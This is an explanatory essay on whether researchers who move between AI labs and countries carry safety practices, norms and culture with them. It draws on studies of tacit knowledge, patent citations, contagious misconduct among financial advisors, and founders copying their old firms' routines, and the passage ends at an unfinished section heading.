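# Does researcher mobility spread safety practices and culture between AI labs and countries?

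## What does it mean for a safety practice to travel with a person?

Researcher mobility is the movement of scientists and engineers between employers or countries, including those who found a new firm or return home from abroad. People who move take their skills with them. Economists have long treated hiring as one way firms learn from each other, and they often trace this learning through patent citations. It is less clear whether people who move also take their standards with them. In artificial intelligence, the standards in question are safety practices, which are the things a lab regularly does to prevent harm, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release.

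Some of these practices are plainly spreading. In November 2025, the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that at least 12 companies had a frontier safety framework, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties tests for severe risks to the safeguards it will then apply. Diffusion is the spread of a practice from one organisation to others, and people changing jobs are only one channel for it. A company can also read a competitor's policy, obey a new law or develop the same idea independently. If a practice appears at a company after someone moves there, that sequence alone doesn't show that the move spread the practice.

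### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

Codified knowledge is set out in papers, code, manuals or policies, and it can spread without its authors. Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person has not written down, and often cannot fully write down. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and a study of laser builders became its classic example.

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories who were trying to copy the design. Nobody he interviewed had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. They learned through visits,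 telephone calls and exchanges of staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described something the papers left out. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor. A builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, but the lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laser would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, and would have built one too. Written information could also make a task seem harder than it was. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One team found this impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister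 rail, and both succeeded completely.

The study is stronger evidence for personal contact than for job moves. Only four of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped involved somebody going to work at the source laboratory, such as on a fellowship or student placement. Visits and calls were enough for the rest. He also warned that a new, experimental field was probably an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge. Written accounts also improved with time. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though the American group that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors.

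A second case helps to separate the kinds of thing that a visit can pass on. For about 20 years physicists in Moscow had reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals died away extremely slowly, and no Western laboratory could reproduce their measurements until a group in Glasgow exchanged visits with them. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, used the episode to distinguish five kinds of knowledge:

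- Concealed knowledge is what the expert keeps back, or what a journal has no room for.
- Mismatched salience means that the expert does not realise what the newcomer needs to hear, and the newcomer does not know what to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge is what people can show but not describe, such as the right amount of grease on a silk thread.
- Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that matters although neither party has noticed it.
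- Uncognizable knowledge resembles the ability to speak one's native language, which people acquire only by living among others who have it.

Concealed knowledge differs from the other kinds because its holders could release it by choosing to publish. Much of what outsiders cannot learn about an AI lab's safety work may be concealed in this way. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists grounds for redacting risk reports that include trade secrets and the risk that someone could exploit the details.

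In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) question the term "tacit knowledge" and ask economists to use it more precisely. Know-how described as tacit may be unwritten simply because nobody has found it worth writing down. If so, a lab could share a practice through a good manual, and nobody would need to move.

### What a lab's safety work consists of

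Four parts of that work recur throughout the debate. They are listed here from most to least codified, an order based on judgement rather than measurement.

The framework is a document that anyone can copy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve of them. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR has also put an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) into the public domain, with placeholder sections for a developer to fill in. A company can therefore have a framework without hiring anyone who has worked under one. But having a framework doesn't ensure that a company carries it out well, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second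 key update* (2025) warns that implementation "can be mixed".

Another practice is protecting model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared cover this protection. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists measures including background checks, teams that watch for insider threats and round-the-clock incident response, and it ties the company's security levels to a public scale from the research institute RAND. An experienced security engineer could build much of this from the published descriptions. Companies keep the exact layout of their defences confidential, but that knowledge is concealed more than tacit.

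Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to put on paper. One engineer can send another the questions and the scoring code, but the hard part is getting a model to show everything it can do, which specialists call elicitation. Only seven of the twelve policies address it. The sapphire experiments involved much the same difficulty. Mistakes in those measurements nearly always made the crystal look worse than it was, so a hasty team would have accepted a low figure and stopped. The Glasgow physicists said they chiefly learned patience from their Russian visitor, who would adjust the apparatus for days before he believed a poor result. A clumsy capability test likewise makes a dangerous model look harmless. Interpreting the scores also takes judgement. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify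 in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

Red teaming means attacking or misusing a system to find its failures before others do. A team can write down the attacks that worked last month, but the developer has probably fixed those. Anthropic has set a goal for its own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the participants combined in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report flaws. This goal makes sense only if some groups are more skilled at red teaming than others.

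### Method, norm and culture

A single safety test can involve three things that a person might bring to a new employer: the method for running the test, the norm that a bad result delays the release, and the culture that leads an engineer with a bad result to expect to be heard. Safety culture is an organisation's shared expectations about how people raise, weigh and act on risk, especially when safety requires sacrifices.

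A company can have a method without the matching norm, or vice versa. In METR's comparison, the coding company Magic's policy covers when to run evaluations and has a condition for halting development, but none for halting deployment. xAI's policy has a condition for halting deployment but doesn't cover when to run evaluations.

Norms are easy to write down, and so they are easy to change. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets a typical one, that a system which reaches the "High" capability level must have sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, went further. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.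 In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It expects to meet some of those recommendations anyway, but says that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. Its methods, including red teaming and bug bounties, stayed largely the same. An employee who left in 2024 and one who left in late 2026 could therefore take nearly the same methods to a new job, but quite different ideas of what a company must do after a bad result.

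Culture is the hardest of these to move. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives examples of a healthy risk culture. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, they include leaders who set the tone and internal reporting channels that staff use and managers answer. Anthropic, for example, promises its staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its policy and protection from retaliation. A company can write down such promises, but not its staff's confidence that a report will change anything.

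There is a theoretical reason to doubt that one recruit could bring such confidence along. According to Taber's (2013) review, a later book by Collins claims that an important form of tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and that individuals only draw on it. If so, a person who leaves a lab keeps the habits she formed there but loses the colleagues who made those habits work. Several people who leave together, for instance to found a company, may keep more of that shared knowledge.

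### The five links

For mobility to spread a practice, five things must all be true:

1. The person carries the practice, which means being able to do it and not just knowing that it exists.
2. The person is allowed to use it at the new employer.
3. The person has the standing to introduce it there.
4. Colleagues keep it up.
5. It would not have arrived anyway.

The requirement is hard to meet because every link must hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, they would all hold about a third of the time.

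A hypothetical example shows where the transfer of a safety practice can fail. Ruth has spent three years at a large AI lab testing whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. When a test gives a worrying result, the lab delays the model's release until a second team has repeated the test. Ruth then joins a smaller competitor.

Ruth carries the practice with her because she ran the tests herself and has learned to distrust an early low score. Her former manager, who read only the summaries, would have brought much less. Collins heard of two failed attempts by laboratories to learn laser building from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

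Permission is more awkward, because the test questions belong to her old employer and she isn't allowed to use them. She can use her general skill to write new ones, which takes her four months. If she had only visited the new lab, she might have told it even less. The laser scientists rarely turned a visitor away, but some answered only the questions the visitor thought to ask, and one told Collins that he gave the truth, "but not the whole truth".

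Ruth's standing depends on who decides about releases. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision; at OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the leadership decides. Ruth's new employer has a similar arrangement, and she is three levels below the people who decide. She persuades the head of research to adopt her method and run the test before each release, but she persuades no one to adopt the norm that a bad result should delay the release.

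Ruth could do the test well without her colleagues keeping it up. Learning by hiring means that a firm's existing staff take up what a new recruit knows, rather than the recruit alone using it. Ruth's first two rounds of testing find nothing and use a good deal of expensive computing time, but her colleagues, having watched her work, persist. The Glasgow group also persisted. From the summer of 1998 until early 1999 they failed to get the Russian result, but Collins found that they never doubted it, because a few days beside the Moscow physicists had convinced them that the Russians were careful and honest. After the group succeeded, one of them repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Two of Ruth's colleagues show a year later that they have learned her test in the same way, by running it while she is on leave.

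The last link depends on what would have happened if Ruth had stayed where she was. Suppose the new lab's largest customer was about to demand a test of this kind, and the lab would have built one nine months later without her. Her move then brought the test forward by nine months, which can matter a great deal if the lab releases several models in that time. Other groups were also close behind in both of Collins's cases. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version of the laser, and in July 1999, a month after the Glasgow success, an Australian group mentioned an independent replication of the sapphire result. The last link is therefore often a matter of how much sooner a practice arrived. It is also the hardest link to check, because an outsider would see Ruth change jobs and the test later appear in her new employer's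 published reports, whether the lab built it because of her or because of the customer's demand.

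## How much know-how do engineers carry between firms?

Economists can see when an engineer changes jobs, but not what know-how the engineer brings along. Patents partly solve this problem. A US patent names its inventors and owner, and it must cite the relevant earlier patents it builds on. Researchers can therefore use patents to follow an inventor from one company to another and count how often the new employer cites the inventor's earlier work.

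### What a citation records

Suppose an engineer patents a way of etching chips at one company in 1984 and is next named on a patent that a competitor applied for in 1988. She probably changed jobs in between. If the competitor had never cited the etching patent before she joined, but cites it three times in the next few years, her arrival may be the reason.

A patent citation is only a rough sign of learning, because patent examiners add many citations and companies add others to avoid lawsuits or clarify their claims. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, still use citations because earlier work found that they track flows of knowledge quite well in large samples.

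This method misses know-how that never leads to a patent. It also misses some of the people who carry know-how, because it counts an inventor as having moved only if she patents at both companies. Singh and Agrawal point out that this could bias the results in either direction. A recruit whose knowledge is out of date may stop patenting, but so may one whose new job, perhaps as a technical manager, is to teach others what she knows. The method may therefore miss some of the people who do most to spread a practice.

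The timing of moves is also uncertain. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, found an average gap of 4.43 years between an inventor's last patent application at the old firm and the first at the new one. The move could have happened at almost any time between the two applications.

### Silicon Valley

Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, used patents to study why semiconductor knowledge seemed to stay in certain places. Chip companies cluster, so a Silicon Valley patent will attract some local citations simply because many of the world's chip engineers work nearby. To account for this, Almeida and Kogut compared the locations of citing patents with those of control patents from the same field and period that did not cite the original invention.

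They then traced the careers of 438 semiconductor patent holders. Engineers in Silicon Valley moved between local firms more often than those in other regions, and knowledge tended to stay in regions where engineers changed jobs locally. The Valley's turnover was exceptionally high. According to a history of the region cited by Singh and Agrawal, average annual staff turnover in the 1970s exceeded 35% at local electronics firms and reached 59% at small ones.

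This is good evidence that job moves and local learning go together, but it can't show how much of the learning the moves caused. Engineers who live near each other also meet at professional associations, drink in the same bars and stay in touch with people they trained with. A region with many job moves is likely to have a lot of this contact too.

### What one hire adds

Comparing individual patents can get closer to the effect of a single hire, but this method has its own bias. Many earlier studies were cross-sectional, meaning they compared recruits' patents with similar patents only after the move. Singh and Agrawal give two reasons why such studies overstate the effect of a hire. Companies like to recruit people whose inventions are unusually good or relevant, and they would have cited those inventions more than average anyway. A company that plans to enter a new field may also hire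 from that field while learning about it in other ways. In Ruth's case, a lab that had already decided to test for biological risks might both hire her and study its competitors' published methods.

They addressed this with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. They took 3,976 single-inventor patents from all fields of technology, with application dates from 1981 to 1990, whose inventors later moved to another firm. They paired each patent with a control from the same technology class and year, whose inventor did not change firms in the following 12 years. They then counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent before and after the move.

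The rates are tiny because each counts one firm's citations to one patent in one year. The average for recruits' patents rose from 0.0140 to 0.0396 citations a year. The table shows these figures multiplied by 1,000.

| Citations a year from the hiring firm, per 1,000 patents | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' earlier patents | 14.0 | 39.6 | +25.6 |
| Control patents | 5.1 | 6.1 | +1.0 |
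| Difference | 8.9 | 33.5 | +24.6 |

Before the move, hiring firms were already citing their future recruits' patents almost three times as often as the controls. Looking only at the period after the move would mean attributing all 33.5 extra citations to the hire. Subtracting the earlier gap of 8.9 leaves 24.6, so the 33.5 figure overstates the effect by more than a third.

The rise from 14.0 to 39.6 is an increase of 183%. The working paper's headline figure is slightly higher, at 202%, because it comes from a regression that also adjusts for each patent's usual citation rate, its age and the calendar year. The published version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), reports 219%. By either estimate, citations to a recruit's earlier patents roughly tripled.

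The absolute gain in citations is a steadier result than the percentage gain, which depends heavily on the low starting point. Singh and Agrawal checked their estimate on a second sample with stricter matching, which also took account of how often the hiring firm had cited each patent and how long its inventor had been patenting. They found matches for 2,543 of the recruits' patents. Both groups in this sample started at only 2.2 citations a year per 1,000 patents, and the estimated gain from the hire was 29.6. As a percentage, this would be several times larger than the headline figure, but it is almost the same as the regression estimate of 28.3 extra citations for the first sample. The stricter sample also showed no rise in citations during the two years before the move, which makes it less likely that the hiring firm was already becoming more interested in the recruit's work.

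Some doubt remains about whether hiring an inventor causes a company to use her ideas. The company might hire her for one reason and begin using her ideas for another at the same time, and the method could not rule this out. Singh and Agrawal therefore prefer to write that hiring "facilitates" the use of a recruit's ideas. Their estimate also applies only to the kind of people companies choose to recruit. An engineer whom nobody was trying to hire would probably bring less.

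### Who uses the recruit's ideas

A tripling of citations may be weaker evidence for learning by hiring than it looks, because the recruit is now one of the firm's inventors and can cite her own earlier work. The economist Herbert Simon warned in 1991 against talking loosely of an organisation "learning" something, and advised asking which of its members had learned it.

In Singh and Agrawal's stricter sample, 13.5 of the 29.6 extra citations came from patents on which the recruit was an inventor, 6.6 from patents by people who had previously patented with her, and 9.5 from patents by others at the firm. The recruit accounted for almost half of the increase, and colleagues who were not past collaborators for about a third.

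These shares may understate how much her colleagues learned. If the recruit and two new colleagues patented something that built on her earlier work, the citation counted as her own, although the colleagues had presumably learned a good deal by working with her. Collins's laser builders learned in much the same way.

Recruits mattered less as their know-how spread, but the decline was very slow, which is harder to explain away. A recruit accounted for about half of the extra use just after she arrived, and for more than a third of the citations to her earlier work throughout the next eight years. A firm that lost her during that time would have lost the main user of her ideas.

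It can be reasonable for a company to leave a subject to one expert, because teaching takes up her time and her colleagues' time. Singh and Agrawal warn managers against assuming that more sharing is always better. For a safety practice, the risk is that everyone finds it convenient to let one person handle it, and the practice stops when she leaves.

### When hiring teaches a firm something new

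Averages hide large differences between hires. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, followed engineers who left US firms for firms based elsewhere, and found three conditions that made a transfer of knowledge more likely:

- The hiring firm was less path dependent, meaning less tied to building on its own earlier work.
- The engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew.
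- The engineer worked outside the new firm's core technologies.

Hiring therefore seems more useful for exploring an unfamiliar subject than for strengthening work on a familiar one. A firm with an established approach needs a newcomer's methods less, and probably has more people who prefer their own. Song and colleagues also found that moves within a country and between countries transferred knowledge similarly well.

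*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Ganco, 2013) studied inventors in the US semiconductor industry who joined competitors or founded start-ups, and found that complex knowledge spread less readily to competitors through job moves. One plausible explanation is that complex work depends on many parts fitting together, and a single recruit brings only some of them. A dangerous-capability test might have this problem if it relied on one person's questions, another's skill at elicitation and a third's software.

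Moving staff between American shipyards in the Second World War spread little know-how. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied yards that built Liberty ships, a standardised cargo vessel. Transfer should have been easy, because the yards made the same product and staff rotated between them. Yards that started later were more productive at the start than the early yards had been, so some knowledge did reach them. Once a yard was in production, however, it did not appear to benefit from what the other yards learned later.

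This fits the finding about path dependence. A new yard could set up its work using other yards' experience, whereas a yard in full production already had its own layout, crews and routines. An AI lab may likewise be easier to influence before it has settled how it tests and releases its models.

The shipyard study also reported that yards quickly forgot what they had learned. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to primary sources in the US National Archives and found much less forgetting. His correction concerns how well a yard kept its own knowledge, so it doesn't overturn the finding about transfer between yards, but it is a reason to be careful with any exact figure about these shipyards.

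### Which firms gain from hiring AI workers

A more recent study, *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025), measures sales instead of patents. It used about 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers who joined 3,502 public companies. For each company, it calculated how AI-intensive the recruits' former employers were, meaning the share of those employers' staff who worked on AI. It then tested whether companies that hired from AI-intensive employers sold more than their capital, materials and workforce would predict.

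A company with twice the score had sales only about a third of one per cent higher. But AI workers made up about 0.2% of all workers in the data, and Wang and colleagues calculate that the gain per person was two to three times as large as the gain from hiring other IT staff.

Companies benefited when they hired from employers that had flat hierarchies or relied on prototypes and controlled experiments, but gained little from hiring elsewhere. Recruits from the flatter and more experimental employers also tended to hold several job titles at once and to receive larger pay rises when they moved. Wang and colleagues conclude that such workplaces produce generalists, who can adapt what they know to a new company.

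The measure of flatness favors large companies because it divides total staff by the number of management levels, which can be at most 12. A corporation with 60,000 employees and 12 levels would score 5,000 and count as much flatter than a start-up with 60 employees and three levels, which would score 20. The apparent benefit of hiring from flat companies may therefore partly be a benefit of hiring from large ones. The measure of experimentation does not have this flaw, because it is a share of the workforce, but it stopped being statistically significant when the analysis included both measures.

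Selection could also explain the results, because successful companies may find it easier to recruit from the best employers. Wang and colleagues found results in the same direction when they used differences in how strictly US states enforce non-competes, contract terms that bar an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. This makes selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

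Wang and colleagues advise hiring companies to flatten their hierarchies and give staff more freedom to experiment, so that they make better use of recruits. The advice is reasonable, but the study tested the traits of the companies that recruits left, not those of the companies they joined. The conditions that Song and colleagues found are better evidence about hiring companies, though they come from an older industry.

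### Knowledge that flows back

The firm that loses an engineer can learn from the move too. Corredoira and Rosenkopf examined 154 semiconductor firms and 450 moves between them from 1980 to 1994. After an inventor moved, her old firm became more likely to cite her new firm's patents. They controlled for alliances between the two firms, hiring in the opposite direction, how similar their technologies were, and how often one had cited the other before.

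The inventor's own skill cannot explain this, since she took it with her. Corredoira and Rosenkopf suggest two other explanations. Former colleagues may keep talking. The paper quotes an executive at the chip maker National Semiconductor who described an industry "where everybody knows everybody" because everyone had worked together at some point. Or the colleagues may start paying attention to a company they had ignored, and read patents that were public all along.

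The effect was strong when the two firms were far apart and much weaker when they were neighbours, probably because neighbours already had many other ways to learn about each other. A researcher who moves from a lab in San Francisco to one in Paris may therefore create more new contact between the labs than one with the same knowledge who moves between two labs in San Francisco.

The return flow could be valuable for safety work. If Ruth's old colleagues start reading her new lab's safety reports, or call her when a test gives a strange result, her move may improve testing at both labs. The return flow also makes the spread of a practice harder to trace, because two labs with similar practices after a move may have learned from each other.

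### What to expect from a lone safety recruit

Suppose Ruth joins a young lab that has never tested for biological risks. Judging by the research on engineers, she has a fair chance of changing something there, because her expertise is new to the lab, few colleagues have a rival method to defend, and the lab's routines are still forming. She would probably change less at a large lab with its own team of biologists, because she would mostly be adding to what the lab already knew.

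Even at the young lab, Ruth would still do much of the work herself. If safety methods spread as patented inventions do, she would account for almost half of the extra use of her methods, and her closest collaborators for another fifth. Her share would shrink only slowly. She therefore could not have counted on two colleagues running her test while she was on leave, as they did. A lab that wanted this result could improve its chances by having colleagues run the test with her from the start.

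The comparison with inventors also overstates what a lone recruit can achieve. An inventor who reuses her own idea produces something of value to her employer, whether or not anyone else understands it. Ruth can run a test by herself, but it prevents harm only if the people who decide on a release take the result into account.

Patents are also a weak proxy for safety work in other ways. A patent describes an invention, but much of a lab's safety work is carefully repeating the same tasks for each new model. Two labs could own the same patented test, and one could run it in an afternoon and accept the first reassuring score. Patents are also public, while safety teams have good reason to keep their test questions and newly found jailbreaks confidential. Few such practices are likely to appear in patent records.

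Patent citations are also slow to accumulate. Corredoira and Rosenkopf cite earlier work finding that citations to a patent peak three to five years after it is granted. Frontier safety frameworks spread faster than that, so a practice could reach the whole industry before it appeared in patent citations.

The most important difference between inventions and safety methods is the new employer's incentive to adopt them. A chip company that hires an inventor expects to profit from her ideas, so her colleagues have good reason to use them. A safety test, however, uses computing time and may delay a product. The figures for inventors are therefore probably closer to an upper limit for safety methods than to a typical case.

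## Do norms and safety habits travel with people too?

Whether someone follows a rule that takes time or money to follow depends partly on her pay, supervisors and colleagues, and all three change when she moves to a new employer. The patent studies therefore can't establish whether people carry norms with them, such as delaying a release after a bad test result. Studies of conduct in other professions are better evidence on this question, though the most careful of them is about bad conduct.

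### Misconduct among financial advisors

Stratton Oakmont was an American investment firm with a reputation for fraud, and the industry eventually expelled it. A 2015 draft of *Is Fraud Contagious?* by Dimmock, Gerken and Graham recounts that many of the firm's advisors then moved to other firms, where their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. The story suggests that misconduct spreads through hiring, but there are other explanations. Dishonest advisors may look for firms that tolerate dishonesty. Colleagues also share the same bonuses and supervision, which could influence their behavior in similar ways.

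The published version of *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) addresses these explanations by studying mergers, which give advisors new colleagues they did not choose. The merging firms may have chosen each other for reasons connected with misconduct, so the study compares branches of the same firm.

Suppose a firm with branches in Atlanta and Boston buys another firm with branches in the same two cities, and the branches in each city combine. Before the merger, only the target firm's Atlanta advisors had a history of misconduct, so only the buyer's Atlanta advisors now work beside people with a record. If the buyer's Atlanta advisors then commit more misconduct than its Boston advisors, the reasons for the merger and company-wide pay or policy can't explain the difference, because both groups went through the same merger and work for the same company.

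Dimmock et al. defined misconduct as substantiated customer complaints about offences such as trading without a client's permission or excessively to earn commissions. They counted offences by an advisor's new colleagues before the merger and by the advisor after it. An advisor was 37% more likely to commit misconduct if the new colleagues had a history of it.

This is a large relative increase in something rare. In the 2015 draft, which covered 483 mergers and gave an estimate of 38%, 1.8% of advisors committed fraud in the three years after a merger. A 37% increase on that base would mean about seven more offenders for every 1,000 advisors. In the draft, a group of colleagues counted as having a history only if the share with a recent offence exceeded the average of 1.14%, so one offender in a branch of 100 was not enough.

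Several checks support the result. Dimmock and colleagues randomly reassigned advisors in the data to other branches of their own firm and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. The largest effect this produced was less than half the one found with the actual branches. The effect was similar for advisors from the buying firm and the target firm, which counts against the idea that advisors just adopted the looser controls of the branch they joined. Leaving out all supervisors barely changed the estimate, so the influence seems to have passed between ordinary colleagues.

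The mergers in the study still differ from a typical job move because they introduce groups of people to each other. In the median merger, 20 advisors from one firm met 32 from the other, spread over three branches. The larger branch also appeared to influence the smaller one more than the reverse, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. strategy+business' *One Bad Apple Spoils the Company* describes a similar pattern in a separate study of "toxic" workers. Employees were more likely to behave that way the more toxic teammates they had. On this evidence, a lone recruit is more likely to adopt her new colleagues' conduct than to change it.

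Conduct can also spread when nobody changes employer. Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman (2018), in *The Geography of Financial Misconduct*, found that a firm was more likely to commit financial misconduct when neighbouring firms did, especially if the firms were of similar size or their chief executives were of similar age. They attribute this to peer influence rather than to regional differences in enforcement. As with patents, a cluster of firms with similar habits is weak evidence that people carried those habits between firms.

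### Does good conduct spread as well?

The merger study did not find that honest colleagues make dishonest ones better, even if colleagues can make each other worse. McQuater's *Viral actions*, based partly on an interview with William Gerken, one of the study's three authors, reports "no significant evidence that good conduct is contagious".

Gerken's explanation distinguishes conforming from learning. If advisors were simply trying to fit in, good and bad colleagues should have had equal and opposite effects. But most advisors behave well most of the time, so a newcomer learns little from watching another one do so. A colleague who cheats and gets away with it is surprising, and may change the newcomer's view of the risks and rewards of cheating.

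The failure to find an effect does not show that there is none, because few advisors had a record of fraud and so few could have reformed. In the draft's figures, about 15% of advisors who had committed fraud in the three years before a merger did so again in the three years after it, compared with 1.65% of the others. An advisor's own past predicted future conduct far better than the past of the new colleagues did.

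The asymmetry may not carry over to AI safety. By Gerken's reasoning, people learn most from rare conduct, and in some labs caution may be rare. Suppose Ruth's new employer has never delayed a model, and she asks for a delay after a worrying test. If the company agrees and nobody's career suffers, her colleagues may speak up more readily. If the leadership overrules her and she is left out of the next release meeting, they learn to keep quiet.

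Good safety practice also has an advantage over fraud because labs can teach it formally. A lab can put its tests in a manual, train new staff to run them and praise people who do it well. As McQuater notes, no training programme teaches advisors how to cheat, so those techniques can pass only through informal contact.

Safety habits and misconduct carry opposite incentives. Advisors' pay often rewards misconduct, so an advisor who learns that it is easy to get away with has a reason to try it. An engineer who learns that a colleague repeats every test would have to do more work to copy the habit. If a recruit from a careless lab mentions that it skipped the second round of testing and nothing went wrong, that lesson may spread faster than Ruth's. The industries are too different for me to call this even a best guess, but the risk that bad habits spread more easily than good ones deserves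 attention when a lab hires.

Financial regulators already act on this risk. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, places extra requirements on any firm that employs a significant number of people from firms FINRA has disciplined.

### Habits that clash with the new employer

The merger study shows colleagues influencing one another, but gives little evidence of what people bring from one job to the next. Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard (2008), in *Unpacking Prior Experience*, studied this at two call centres belonging to a large American insurer. Most of the employees were claims adjusters, who investigate and settle customers' claims. The insurer assessed employees' knowledge and skill separately from their job performance, which it rated in an annual review. Dokko and colleagues could therefore examine how prior experience in the same occupation affected performance, holding skill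 constant.

The study had both ratings for 197 employees. It also used records of applicants the company did not hire to correct for the fact that employers choose recruits partly for their experience.

Experience raised skill, and skill raised performance, but among equally skilled employees, those with more experience performed worse. Each unit of experience, measured on a logarithmic scale, raised the skill rating by 0.06 points. Each point of skill raised performance by 0.86 points on a six-point scale, so experience improved performance by about 0.05 points through skill. It also lowered performance directly by 0.06 points. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and experience did not predict performance overall.

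Dokko and colleagues attribute the loss to habits and assumptions from earlier jobs. Many insurers expect adjusters to haggle over claims, but this company charged high prices and competed on service. When a customer complained about a late appraiser, one recruit from another insurer gave the customer the appraiser's telephone number. The recruit's manager thought this completely inadequate and said the recruit should have called the appraiser himself. Another manager said that people "are weighed down by the baggage they bring in".

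Further tests fit this explanation. Experience in unrelated occupations carried no such penalty, and controlling for frequent job changes or high salaries did not remove it. The penalty was smaller for employees whom supervisors rated as adaptable and for those who felt they fitted the company's culture. The estimated penalty disappeared for employees who rated their fit at just under four out of five. That result comes from only 104 people, though, and good reviews may make employees feel that they fit in.

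Dokko and colleagues had expected the penalty to shrink as employees settled in and their old habits faded, but found no significant sign of this. This is fairly good evidence that people carry ways of working between employers and that these can last, but it is not evidence that the habits spread to colleagues. Studies of patents can separate a recruit's use of her own ideas, which made up almost half of the extra use, from her colleagues' use of them. The call-centre study measured only the recruits, so it can't show whether their colleagues picked up their habits.

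The insurer also decided what counted as good performance. A habit that lowers an employee's rating fits badly with that employer, but it isn't necessarily a bad habit. If Ruth's new lab rewards quick releases, her insistence on repeating a test could lower her annual rating for the same reason it was valuable at her old lab. She would then have to choose between her standards and her rating, and the lab might lose the part of her experience it most needed.

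### What founders bring with them

Founders do not have to fit into an existing culture, so new firms are a better place to look for norms that survive a move. In *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, Phillips (2005) studied Silicon Valley law firms from 1963 to 1996. Partners own and run a law firm, while associates are employees hoping for promotion. Phillips identified 134 firms whose founders had come from another firm in the Valley, and asked whether the old firm's record on promoting women predicted when the new one would have its first woman partner.

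The new firm was more likely to promote a woman to partner if the old firm had had a woman partner for a larger share of its history. When old firms had the same record on women partners, new firms were less likely to promote a woman if the old firm had employed women associates for longer. Women's chances of promotion were worst where the old firm had employed women associates for many years and never promoted any.

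Founders might have chosen to work at firms that shared their views. Phillips controlled for this using the proportion of women at each level when the founder first joined the old firm. Founders who had joined firms with more women partners were more likely to promote women later, so some founders did choose firms that shared their views. The old firm's longer record still mattered after this adjustment.

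Phillips concludes that founders copied their old firm's routines, such as how it scheduled work or assigned cases, and that the effects on women came with those routines. In the main analysis, the old firm's record of women partners made a difference, but working alongside women partners for more years had no clear effect. In about a quarter of the sample, the founder had never overlapped with a woman partner but the old firm had had one earlier. The old firm's record also mattered less when the new firm had a very different ratio of associates to partners, a rough sign that it organised its work differently.

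Founders may not know what they are copying. A law firm might offer generous parental leave but quietly hold it against those who take it. A founder who admires the policy could copy both it and the promotion criteria that undermine it. Similarly, an AI start-up could copy a larger lab's release checklist along with the lab's custom of letting the product team overrule a failed check.

Founders who had been associates at their old firm reproduced its pattern more strongly than those who had been partners. For a firm that had had a woman partner for half its history, the effect was 2.84 times as strong when the founder had been an associate. Phillips suggests that associates have usually seen only one way of running a firm, whereas partners often leave because they disagree with it. Craig Johnson, for example, left the Valley's leading firm, Wilson Sonsini, and helped to found the Venture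 Law Group partly to organise work and share profits differently. Clients reportedly noticed no change in how the firm dealt with them. A senior person who leaves over a disagreement may therefore reject the disputed practice and keep much of the rest. This may also apply to AI companies such as Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI.

The exact multiples deserve little weight, because only 18 of the 134 firms had a woman partner by 1996 and the main model fitted about 30 variables to those 18 events. A comparison with firms that had no parent in the Valley is more reassuring, because it covered 421 firms, about 50 of which promoted a woman. It showed the same pattern. Firms whose founders came from parent firms with women partners promoted women sooner than firms without a parent, and those whose founders came from parent firms where women had long been only associates did so later.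 However, Phillips did not observe any routine being copied and inferred the transfer from the resemblance between the firms.

### New leaders in old organisations

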